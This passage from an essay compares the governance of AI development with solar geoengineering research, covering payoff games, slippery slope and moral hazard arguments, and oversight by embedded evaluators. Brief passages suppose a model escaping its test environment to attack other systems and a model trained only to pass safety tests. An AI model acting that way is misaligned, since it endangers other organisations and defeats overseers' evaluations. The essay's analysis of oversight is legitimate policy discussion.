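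Whatever Y does, X does better by carrying on. X gets 12 instead of 8 if Y slows down, and 3 instead of 0 if Y carries on. Y reasons in the same way, so both carry on and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would each get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Country A could let another country go first, but X cannot let Y go first, because some of Y's earnings would come from X's customers. The table does not include harm to anyone outside the two companies.

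The problem changes if each company decides that carrying on alone is dangerous even for the winner, so that the 12 falls to 6. X would then slow down if it expected Y to do so, since 8 is more than 6, but would still carry on if it expected Y to carry on. The companies would mainly need reliable information about each other. Under the first table they also need penalties, because each would carry on even if it trusted the other to slow down. When AI executives say they would slow down if the others did, they could be describing either situation, and someone drafting an agreement would be safer to assume the first table.

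### Grants, patents and disapproval

Withholding grants held back geoengineering because its researchers had few other sources of money. According to AI Impacts, most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and climate scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which do not recommend experiments. It says government funders seem to follow those reports and the advice of scientists in their own countries. Frontier AI companies pay for their research out of sales, shares and loans. They do not apply to research councils for money to build models such as Claude, so withholding grants would not hold them back.

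Patents matter most when competitors can copy a product by examining it. A new reflective particle is likely to be that kind of product, so a patent pledge like the one ARIA's teams signed removes much of the chance of profit. AI companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access, so they would still have their models, computers and customers if all their patents lapsed.

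Professional disapproval deters people who need their colleagues' good opinion. A university climate scientist depends on other climate scientists to review papers, award grants and recommend appointments, so even an unenforced taboo could keep solar geoengineering almost entirely out of the journals. An AI researcher at a company mostly needs the approval of an employer, and the pay more than makes up for a cold reception at an academic conference. Karpf keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year, and mentions pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for top engineers at its competitors.

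Disapproval from AI companies' own employees might have more effect, since the companies pay so much to keep them. So far, employees who signed statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* have asked governments for help and kept working. If a large number of them refused to train a particular model, the company could not replace them quickly. The geoengineering disputes don't show how such a refusal would turn out, because nobody involved worked for a company that needed the experiment to succeed.

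### Geoengineering acquires investors

Some geoengineering research no longer depends on grants. Stardust, an American-Israeli company, announced $60 million in funding in October 2025. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* reports that Stardust's chief executive has promised not to deploy the technology without governments' approval. The article adds that a competitor might make no such promise and could operate from the high seas, outside any country's territory.

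The sum is tiny by AI standards, since the five companies above spend as much in about forty minutes. But the money brings in people with a different interest in the result. If SCoPEx had shown that calcium carbonate did unexpected damage in the stratosphere, the Harvard team could have published the finding and counted the experiment a success. Stardust's investors would probably have lost their money, because their return depends on someone eventually using the product.

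Stardust has also begun to propose standards for its own industry. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, by Waxman, Spector and colleagues at the company (2026), sets out requirements for any stratospheric aerosol injection system. The particles should be made of compounds that meet existing safety rules for people and the environment, and their concentration at ground level should stay far below the legal limits for fine dust. Operators should be able to measure and adjust the effect on sunlight within about a month, region by region, and to start and stop gradually. These demands are sensible, and the paper states that governments are responsible for setting the rules.

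It also favours designing particles to meet such requirements over imitating volcanoes with sulphate. That preference could benefit Stardust, which hopes to supply designed particles, whereas anyone can buy sulphur dioxide. The preference may still be right. Waxman and colleagues cite earlier researchers who wanted solid particles because sulphate can damage the ozone layer and heat the stratosphere. A government could start from the list, but it would need advice from scientists with no commercial interest on how strict each requirement should be. The paper leaves open how sure anyone must be that a system meets the requirements, and how to check.

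Two meetings in Reykjavik in October 2026 showed how far the field had widened. Thousands of people attended the Arctic Circle Assembly, where at least six sessions touched on solar geoengineering. The private Global Risk and Stabilization Summit followed, drawing more than 250 people from six continents for three days, according to Heatmap News. Joshua Elliott, chief scientist at Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit that organised the summit, attributed the new interest to despair over emissions and called Donald Trump's second election "such a nail in the coffin".

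DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* describes the same week with more unease. DSG, which Talati founded, works on the governance of solar geoengineering. It welcomed the wider attention but noticed "new actors with significant financial and technical interests" arriving quickly, while people from the Global South made up a small share of the summit. Some participants wanted to speed up the field with fewer constraints. DSG doesn't name them or say how much money they have, so its account is an early warning from an interested observer and doesn't measure the industry's power.

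All this makes geoengineering somewhat more like AI, but an important difference is that only governments are likely to buy cooling on a large scale, and they can decline. An AI company has many kinds of customers, and none of them alone can decide that the product will not be used.

### Where AI's money gives regulators a hold

AI companies' heavy spending makes them reluctant to stop, but it also makes them easy to find. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, so few companies can do it, and they get most of their chips from a handful of designers and manufacturers. A regulator could draw up a fairly complete list of the companies a restriction needed to cover, and might enforce the restriction by controlling the supply of chips. Small geoengineering releases are harder to find because they need less equipment. Make Sunsets carried out its releases with balloons.

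Companies that raise money from the public also have to disclose more. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments became known through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets. Stardust is privately owned and has to disclose far less. Large AI companies increasingly need outsiders' money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders (all but Microsoft) spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and that some are looking to borrow or raise more. Lenders could require safety audits as a condition, though they have more obvious reasons to ask about profits.

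Investors react to how fast AI companies are building, but they do not consistently favour caution. On 30 October 2026 the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 2.9 percent, partly because AI companies were spending so much. On 5 November it fell 5.5 percent, as investors feared that newly elected Democrats would limit data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cautions that coverage of the second fall also mentioned doubts about AI share prices and did not establish the election as the only cause.

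Such falls make an AI restriction politically risky in a way that no geoengineering ban has been. Trump blamed the Democrats for the loss and told Americans that their retirement savings had dropped because of the election, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. The wider economy could suffer as well. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, consider the effects of a 25, 35 or 50 percent fall in the S&P 500. Households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less, and the projected drop in spending is large by historical standards. Mitra and Rapach worry about a change in investors' mood, which could come with or without a restriction. But a sudden halt to frontier development is an obvious possible trigger, which is a reason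 to prefer limits that companies and investors can see coming.

Money has not made the industry politically safe. Mollman cites a Newsweek analysis which found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats in the midterms than those who opposed them. Republicans were friendlier to data centres and did badly overall, so party may explain much of the pattern, but supporting the industry did not save the members who lost.

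### The charge of self-interest

Leaders of AI companies have asked for a slowdown, but profit may still keep them racing. In the second payoff table, a company in a race has good reason to want all its competitors to slow down with it, but no reason to slow down alone. The request therefore shows that the executives recognize this problem, but not that they would keep an agreement.

Karpf goes further and argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but says the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. The sale went ahead ten weeks after the essay. Karpf also objects that Amodei wants governments to require the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would give the company an advantage over competitors that do not yet do them.

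The objection is most specific about embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government insists on them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, doing the same work for a fifth of their pay, will sooner or later apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the energy company Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books before it collapsed.

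The point about evaluators is strong and applies to any restriction that relies on inspectors whom the company can dismiss. The broader charge proves less, because a slowdown can favour the leading company and still be good for its competitors and the public. Suppose an agreement to slow down would preserve X's lead over Y, giving X 10 and Y only 6. Y would still do better than if it raced, which would give it 3. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, welcomed the idea, though a few words of agreement were easy to give.

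What a company gives up is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's postponed training run and its 14-day wait are real but small sacrifices, and the company chose both itself. A law requiring that evaluators be paid from public funds, and that only a regulator could dismiss them, would meet much of Karpf's objection. It would also take the choice out of Anthropic's hands, so whether the company supported such a law would help show its motives.

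## Testing the slippery slope argument

The slippery slope argument is that research makes harmful deployment more likely. Niclas Hällström, who supports the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, writes of attempts to "normalise real-world research and move the world down a slippery slope". Anyone who wants to stop research that does no damage itself has to cite some later harm, and harmful deployment is the most direct one.

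### The argument in numbered premises

Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, sets out the argument for stratospheric aerosol injection roughly like this:

1. If scientists research the technology, their research will lead to deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons not to deploy it.
3. Therefore scientists ought not to research it.

The argument depends on the word "decisive." Callies, a philosopher, also considers a version with only "serious" reasons, but its conclusion does not follow because other reasons can outweigh serious ones. For example, a surgeon has a serious reason not to cut a patient open but may have a better reason to operate.

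The slippery slope argument is a causal one, which holds that a research programme builds up "institutional momentum" towards use. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, contrasts it with a logical slippery slope, where accepting one act leaves no principled ground for rejecting a worse one. In a logical version, a scientist who runs a climate model would have to approve of spraying sulphur dioxide to be consistent, and nobody claims this.

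### How research could lead to use

Andow repeats a list of possible sources of this momentum, which Callies compiled from several writers. Scientists generally want their projects to continue. People like to justify what they have already spent. New institutions promote the work they were set up to do, and even harmless research creates a group of experts who may lobby for the next stage. People also have a cultural habit of building whatever they can.

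Careers and institutions have outlasted individual experiments. SCoPEx ended in 2024, but David Keith, who used to run Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, now leads a centre at the University of Chicago, where the university is supporting ten permanent faculty posts. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* also describes Reflective, a nonprofit that wants to "radically accelerate" the research. Its funding rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $7.6 million in 2026. People at both organisations have an interest in further study, but their reasons to want deployment are less obvious, since a professor with a permanent post keeps it even if the method proves useless.

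According to SRM360, Stardust, by contrast, wants government contracts for deployment and aims to be capable of it by the end of the decade. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) objects that no legitimate public body has yet decided whether anyone should use the technology. DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) notes that Stardust has also hired a law firm to lobby the US government. Its chief executive told DW that the company was informing policymakers about its work and the need for oversight. That may be true, but a company lobbying about a product it hopes to sell is what the slippery slope argument predicts.

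Research also lowers technical barriers for people who had no part in it, even if every scientist involved is careful and well-meaning. Make Sunsets cites the work of prominent academics on its website as the basis for its balloon releases, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025). Two researchers who criticised Stardust admitted that they could not make investors or start-ups behave differently.

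The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has the most developed account of how a society might get stuck. For McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, people are locked in to a technology when they keep it because abandoning it would cost too much, and not because it is good. She describes four feedbacks that could have this effect:

- **Economies of scale.** A programme is expensive to start, so funders find it easier to continue an existing one than to begin a better one.
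- **Learning effects.** Researchers improve the method they are already using, which makes untried alternatives look worse by comparison.
- **Adaptive expectations.** People get used to what exists. Children who grew up under a paler sky might not miss the blue.
- **Coordination effects.** Each country's programme gives other countries a reason to speed up their own, as in the nuclear arms race.

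The last of these looks more plausible now than when McKinnon wrote. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage.

McKinnon adds that at some point the only way to test the technology fully is to deploy it around the world. Research and use would then be the same activity, and stopping the research would risk a sudden rise in temperature. This is a strong point about the final stage of research, but it does little to show whether a balloon flight leads there.

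None of these mechanisms is enough to make deployment wrong. If scientists found aerosol injection safe and governments then chose it for good reasons, research would have led to deployment without a slippery slope. Andow therefore defines the troubling kind of momentum more narrowly, as the kind in which the decision to deploy would not respond properly to moral reasons against it. The mechanisms matter if they would keep a project going after bad results.

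### Two reasons to continue, and a reply

Callies doubts both premises. Research often doesn't lead to development. In the pharmaceutical industry, only about one compound in nine gets that far. Even a finished technology may go unused. South Africa spent a couple of decades on research and built a working nuclear bomb, then gave up the programme and dismantled what it had made.

The drug figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is the chance for a single compound, while opponents of geoengineering worry that someone will use any one of several methods. If nine compounds each had an independent one-in-nine chance, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 65 percent. South Africa is better evidence, since its government gave up something that worked and had already been paid for. But every other country that built nuclear weapons has kept them, and the first to build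 them used them within weeks.

Callies's other reason is that nobody yet knows whether deployment would always be wrong. He agrees that there are decisive reasons against deploying now, when so little is known about the effects, but he knows of nobody who is proposing that. Ruling out deployment forever would require weighing the reasons for and against it in circumstances that have not yet arisen. More research may be the only way to learn whether the harm would outweigh the benefit.

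Andow accepts these criticisms of the argument as Callies states it, but thinks opponents have a better one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated research programme will gain so much momentum that people deploy the technology despite serious moral reasons against it, with catastrophic results.
2. When there is a credible threat of catastrophe, the right response is to take precautions, which can include not doing whatever poses the threat.
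3. Therefore people should take precautions, which include not starting such a programme unless regulation can effectively counter the momentum.

This version of the argument needs much less proof. A United Nations climate panel reported "low agreement" among experts in 2022 on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow thinks the panel asked the wrong question, because experts can disagree about whether something will happen and still regard it as a credible threat.

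The argument's weakness is that it now depends almost entirely on what counts as a "credible" threat. Andow leaves open which kinds of research pose one, and does not defend the precautionary principle itself. Precaution can also favour research, since climate change and a desperate government deploying an untested method are credible threats of catastrophe too.

McKinnon replies, following the philosopher Henry Shue, that people must act without waiting for exact odds if the possible losses are massive, the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating. A sudden end to a long deployment would cause massive losses, and lock-in is a fairly well-understood mechanism by which this could happen. She says it is an open empirical question whether the conditions are accumulating. If they are, the research is itself a danger and cannot serve as a precaution against climate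 change.

Even so, she does not call for a moratorium. She wants overseers to watch for lock-in and to be able to slow or shut down a programme easily, for instance by withdrawing its funding or ethical approval. She would exempt no research in advance, not even computer modelling. Running a programme without these safeguards would wrong future people even if all went well, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong.

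Callies's own proposals are similar. He would have a regulator approve each move from one stage to the next, perhaps by a unanimous vote, and would pay a "red team" to look for faults in the work of the "blue team" developing the technology. He would also give the public a formal say, as a check on insiders who might fail to stop when they should. The three philosophers disagree about the slippery slope argument, but all favor regulated research.

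The sharper disagreement is with people who think regulation will fail. The non-use initiative predicts that companies and politicians will appropriate the research whatever codes of conduct scientists adopt. ARIA's procedure is an early test of the opposite view, that regulation can work, but it covers only projects that ARIA funds and gives nobody power over Stardust.

### Sixty years without deployment

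Gruener (2026) complains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that six decades after the first papers on reflecting sunlight, nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. Gruener, who runs Reflective, has published a plan of 45 research activities meant to settle the matter.

Most of the research so far has been done on computers. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* counts nine outdoor activities, including three that ended early, and says that only a few were unambiguously solar geoengineering experiments. No one has deployed the technology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* reports that British research projects ended in 2014 without leading to anything more.

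Experts asked to imagine the future of geoengineering also saw little sign of a slippery slope. For *'Slippery slope' or 'uphill struggle'?*, Bellamy and Healey brought sixteen people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups to London for a day. The participants worked in four groups to write twenty-year scenarios for two ways of reflecting sunlight and two ways of removing carbon dioxide. The scenarios contained so many obstacles that Bellamy and Healey called the prospect of geoengineering an "uphill struggle" and suggested that governments should encourage research responsibly instead of holding it back. The scenarios are a useful record of what informed people expected in the late 2010s, but they are not evidence of what a large programme would do. Most of the participants also worked in Britain, where the SPICE team had cancelled its field test a few years earlier.

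All of this is weak evidence against the slippery slope argument, because opposition may have prevented the slide. The Salata Institute (2024) attributes the slow progress to concerns about the technology's risks, and puts worldwide funding from 2008 to 2021 at about $95 million. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, describe funders who were under pressure from both sides and avoided large commitments. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a large programme runs for years without serious opposition.

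The recent growth of the field is equally hard to interpret. Stardust's investors have now put in $75 million, more than any government or charity has committed, according to SRM360. Earlier research might have started a slide towards deployment, as an opponent could argue, or people might be turning to geoengineering because the outlook for the climate has worsened. Heatmap News points out that the United Nations now considers the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C out of reach.

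Better evidence would come from a project that got bad results. If Stardust's particle turned out to damage the ozone layer, for example, and the company dropped it, the slippery slope argument would look weaker. If the company kept seeking contracts anyway, Andow's worry would look justified. SCoPEx could not provide such a test because it never released anything.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the argument depends on its details. Suppose that research can lead to deployment only through four steps:

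1. A small research programme grows into a large one.
2. The large programme produces a method that seems to work.
3. Someone builds the aircraft and the supply of particles.
4. A government decides to use them.

If each of the four steps has a 50 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of deployment is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If each step has a 90 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. Someone who considered each step separately might find either 50 or 90 percent reasonable, but the higher figure makes deployment more than ten times as likely.

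Momentum would make the later steps more likely than the earlier ones. If the four steps had chances of 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the chance of deployment would be about 25 percent. A good regulator would counter that momentum. If every step had a 90 percent chance, a strict review that cut one of them to 20 percent would lower the chance of deployment from 66 percent to about 15. This is the argument for stage gates, and it holds only if the reviewers are willing to refuse.

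These totals still do not measure how much difference research makes to the chance of deployment, on which the argument depends. A government facing deadly heatwaves might spray sulphur dioxide without any research programme, because volcanic eruptions have already shown that it cools the Earth.

| Chance of each step | Deployment with research | Difference if the chance without research is 2% | Difference if it is 10% |
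|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 4 points higher | 4 points lower |
| 90% | 66% | 64 points higher | 56 points higher |

Research can make deployment less likely if scientists find faults that deter a government otherwise willing to take the risk.

The risk also depends on how likely a deployment is to be harmful. Suppose that half of deployments would be harmful after research, and nine in ten without it. If the chance of deployment without research is 10 percent, the chance of harmful deployment without research is 9 percent. With research, it is about 3 percent if each step has a 50 percent chance, but 33 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. Research makes deployment safer in both cases, but in the second it makes deployment so much more likely that the overall chance of harmful deployment rises.

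A supporter of Andow's version of the precautionary principle could reply that a 3 percent risk is still a credible threat of catastrophe. But a 9 percent risk is too, and someone who applies the principle only to the research will miss this larger risk.

### Why the slope is steeper in AI

Most of these steps have disappeared in AI. A team that releases a few kilograms of chalk still has no fleet of aircraft, but a company that has trained a frontier model already has a usable product and can start using it the same day, at a small fraction of what the training cost. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own testing and monitoring. So while Callies could reasonably doubt that research leads to deployment in geoengineering, it does for nearly every frontier model that turns out well.

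The moral premise needs to be narrower, because hardly anyone thinks there are decisive reasons against deploying AI models in general. People use them every day, mostly without harm. The argument has to be about models that their developers cannot reliably control, and about whether a company would choose not to deploy one.

Most of the mechanisms are stronger in AI than in solar geoengineering. Anthropic's hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments are a larger sunk cost than any climate scientist has faced. Economies of scale favour developers that already have customers and data centres. The public is used to the products. Coordination effects are the strongest, since companies and governments already describe AI development as a race.

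Two further mechanisms have no real equivalent in geoengineering. Revenue from one model helps pay for training the next, while a scientist who finishes an experiment has to apply for another grant. AI models also now do much of the work of building their successors, so each model speeds up the development of the next.

This second mechanism weakens one obvious safeguard. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies are debating, among other options, whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. The geoengineering equivalent, keeping a particle in the laboratory, would prevent deployment altogether, but an AI company would still be deploying its model internally, probably on the research where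 it could do most to speed up the next model.

Some evidence suggests that the companies respond to bad news. Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic has put off a pretraining run. On the other hand, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards for release. That was a sensible response to a risk if the safeguards are good enough, but an example of the momentum Andow describes if they are not. The announcement alone cannot show whether they are good enough, which is a reason to have outsiders judge.

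Halting research would also do more to prevent deployment in AI than in solar geoengineering. Governments could spray sulphur dioxide without studying it first, whereas a model has to be trained before anyone can deploy it. A worldwide halt to training would therefore bring the chance of deploying a more powerful model close to zero while the halt lasted.

A halt by one company would do much less. Suppose five companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of building a certain dangerous model within two years. The chance that at least one builds it is about 97 percent, and if one company stops, that chance falls only to about 94 percent. The real effect could be larger if the company that stopped had been the leader and the others had been copying its methods, or smaller if they hired its staff. Still, the slippery slope argument supports a collective AI pause far better than a unilateral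 one.

A restriction on the most capable models may not need a slippery slope argument. Andow discusses an example from the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who points out that nobody would make such an argument against dropping a Ming vase, because dropping it is breaking it. Similarly, if a model can break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, training and testing it are already dangerous. The argument matters more for research that is safe now but makes dangerous models easier to build later.

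### Whether safety research can stay off the slope

Evaluation and alignment research are the parts of AI research that supporters of a pause would most like to keep. Evaluation is the easier of the two to separate from the rest, because outsiders can test an existing model without training a better one, and their jobs need not depend on its release. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, publication, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". This arrangement is close to Callies's red team, and the last two rules partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired, although the company wrote the rules itself.

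Evaluation can also advance a project. A good result gives a company a reason to continue, and a bad one shows its engineers what to fix. The fix is harmless if it removes the danger, but not if it only teaches the model to pass the test. Evaluators could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret from the developer.

Alignment research is harder to separate, because a model that does what its users intend is a better product. Reinforcement learning that makes a model more helpful and honest, for example, also makes it easier to sell. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023, they also have a reason to want capable models built, because they need such models to study. But they could reasonably study existing capable models for some time before asking for stronger ones.

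OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making safety research a condition of further development. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The check would come before the model is finished, which is the right time if a trained model is already a usable product. But the people writing the documentation would work for a company that wanted the run to continue, whereas Callies's regulator could withhold approval without losing anything.

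## Testing the moral hazard argument

According to the moral hazard argument, the mere prospect of a remedy makes people take less care to avoid danger. This argument helped keep scientists away from solar geoengineering before 2006, and it gives people a reason to object to the research even if they are sure that nobody will ever deploy the technology. In AI, the same argument would count against alignment research.

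### What insurers mean by moral hazard

Moral hazard is an insurance term for taking less care to prevent a loss because someone else will pay for it. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, give the example of property owners with fire insurance, who may do less to prevent fires because the insurer bears most of the risk. They also cite the legal scholar Albert Lin, who compares geoengineering research to an insurance policy, with the government as the insurer and the public as the insured. If people know the government has a backup plan, they may do less to cut emissions.

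The comparison with insurance is loose, because nobody has promised to cool the planet the way a fire insurer promises to pay, and cooling would undo only part of the damage. The insurer also charges a premium for taking on the owner's risk. A country that keeps emitting passes much of the harm to other countries and later generations without paying them a premium, whether or not anyone studies geoengineering. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, calls the term "moral hazard" a misnomer and prefers to say that geoengineering might crowd out emissions cuts.

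Crowding out need not be a mistake. If a new technology reduces the damage from warming, it might make sense to spend a little less on preventing warming. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, therefore use the term moral hazard only for people who become too optimistic about their protection. On their definition, someone who gets health insurance and takes up mountain climbing is an example of moral hazard only if the likely injuries exceed what the policy covers.

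The argument also combines three claims: that individuals will do less to cut emissions, that governments will do less, and that fossil-fuel companies will use the prospect of cooling as an excuse to carry on. Researchers have tested the first claim far more than the other two, partly because individuals are easier to recruit for studies.

### Experiments on individuals

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk and colleagues (2016) gave 658 Germans €10 each. Participants could keep the money or buy carbon offsets, which cost €1 for every 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide cancelled. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of stratospheric aerosol injection. Another read extra material on future warming, so that the researchers could check whether a longer text alone made a difference, and they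 found that it did not.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a national carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Some had first read a summary of solar geoengineering.

These participants acted alone, but climate policy depends on what others do. For *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues put 120 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 units of game money a round. Any money a student spent on cutting emissions protected the whole group. In one version, the groups could then also cool the planet for free, which reduced the remaining damage but could not remove it.

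Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo took more care to hide what they were testing. Their 2,284 American participants read short texts on several topics, including abortion and gene editing, and earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about them. They could then keep the money or give it to a charity working on climate change, global poverty or the long-term future.

| Experiment | What it measured | Without geoengineering | With geoengineering |
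|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | Offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.00 | 4.59 |
| Cherry and colleagues, carbon tax | Support for the tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Cherry and colleagues, group game | Units spent on cutting emissions, out of 100 | 32.6 | 41.0 |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Participants giving to the climate charity | 14.3% to 14.8% | 15.4% |

People did not reduce their efforts in any of the four. The apparent increases are less certain. The raw differences in offsets and in support for the tax could easily be due to chance. They become statistically significant, at about 0.8 offsets and 3.5 percentage points, only after the researchers adjust for other factors. Some of those factors were opinions participants gave after the reading, such as how well they thought offsets or the tax would work. The reading may have changed those opinions too, in which case adjusting for them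 can distort the result.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo calculated how large an effect they could rule out, and concluded that reading about solar geoengineering changed the chance of giving to the climate charity by less than five percentage points in either direction. This is a loose limit, because only about 15 percent gave to that charity, so a five-point drop would mean losing a third of the donors.

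Larger and newer studies also find little effect on average. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and measured their support for an American environmental nonprofit. Mentioning geoengineering made almost no difference unless the messengers and wording were extreme. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan and colleagues, 2025) found no average change in support for emissions cuts among 2,509 Americans, though readers became more likely to see climate change as a daunting problem that nobody could solve without such cuts.

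One possible explanation is that the idea frightens people. In the German experiment, participants who thought aerosol injection was mostly ineffective, or couldn't judge it, bought more offsets after reading about it. Merk and colleagues suggest these participants wanted to make its use less likely.

SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a study in which support for emissions cuts did fall when the text called solar geoengineering a "great solution" that left little else to do, but not when the description was neutral. Most of the experiments used balanced texts written by researchers, but a company that sells cooling has an obvious reason to write one-sided ones.

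The second comes from a newer game, in which Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well the cooling worked and how certain its effects were. Having the option still generally led players to cooperate more on cutting emissions, but they cut less as the technology became more effective and more predictable. Players who stood to gain most from cooling tended to cut less, and those it might hurt cut more. So the earlier findings may hold only while solar geoengineering remains speculative and alarming, and successful research would make it less so.

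### The cost of expecting others to slacken

Fear of moral hazard can do damage even when there is no moral hazard. In a game first published in 2022, Andrews and colleagues gave four "citizens" 100 tokens each, worth a cent apiece. A simulated disaster would wipe out the tokens unless the citizens together paid 160 tokens to prevent it. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could also try geoengineering for free, which would either prevent the disaster or fail without doing harm.

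The policymaker knew geoengineering's chance of success, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used it, and they paid about the same amount either way. But many policymakers did not trust the citizens to keep paying. Ninety-nine percent of policymakers used geoengineering when its chance of success was 90 percent, but only 39 percent did when the chance was 10 percent. Even then, as long as the citizens kept paying, using it could only help.

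Online volunteers played the policymakers, and the game left out every danger of real geoengineering. Even so, it shows how someone could reject a useful backup because they guessed wrong about how other people would behave. A legislator who blocked alignment research to keep AI companies nervous might make the same mistake, although companies have stronger reasons to ease off than the citizens in this game.

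### Governments and fossil-fuel companies

Antoan and colleagues conclude that moral hazard should not discourage research as long as the public gets realistic messages. Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of geoengineering, objected in an online discussion of their paper that public opinion does not determine climate policy. He noted that polls already show most Americans in favour of faster emissions cuts, but the cuts have not followed. Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher who is much more sympathetic to the research than Corry, agreed and gave gun control as another example of a popular policy that governments do not adopt.

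Governments could weaken climate policy without anyone changing their opinions. *Mirage on the Horizon* (2023) uses an economic model of carbon taxes to show how this could happen. Energy companies decide whether to invest in clean technology partly based on the carbon taxes they expect in ten or twenty years. A government cannot bind its successors to a high tax, and a geoengineering breakthrough would give later governments a reason to lower it, since each ton of carbon dioxide would do less harm. Companies that expect this have less reason to invest in clean technology now, and a survey of voters would not detect that effect.

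The evidence from real governments is thin. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, point to Britain, where ministers received extensive advice on geoengineering from 2009. By 2021 British emissions had fallen by more than 30 percent, and Parliament had made a net zero target legally binding. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that nobody knows what Britain would have done without that advice. The British research programme was also small and ended in 2014, so it gave ministers little reason to rely on geoengineering. In SRM360's 2025 *Emissions survey* of 29 specialists, some expected solar geoengineering to delay progress on emissions, while others expected it to lead to faster cuts.

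The claim about fossil-fuel companies is the most plausible of the three and the least tested. Wagner, whose own experiment found little effect on the public, said in *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". He is sure that those interests will use geoengineering as another reason to do too little.

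It is less clear how much the excuse would achieve. The climate scientist Mike MacCracken, in the same discussion as Corry, doubts that countries will return to coal and oil now that wind and solar power are usually the cheapest sources of electricity. Corry replies that fossil-fuel companies have invested heavily in existing equipment, still earn high short-term returns and have better political connections than their competitors. On this view, an excuse could help these companies a great deal, because it would only have to delay a change already under way.

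### Convenient arguments

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, explains why people should be wary of a common argument for research. Gardiner, a philosopher, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but countries are failing to do it.
2. If they keep failing, the world may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
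3. Geoengineering would then be the lesser evil.
4. Nobody will be able to choose it unless research starts soon.
5. Therefore research should start now.

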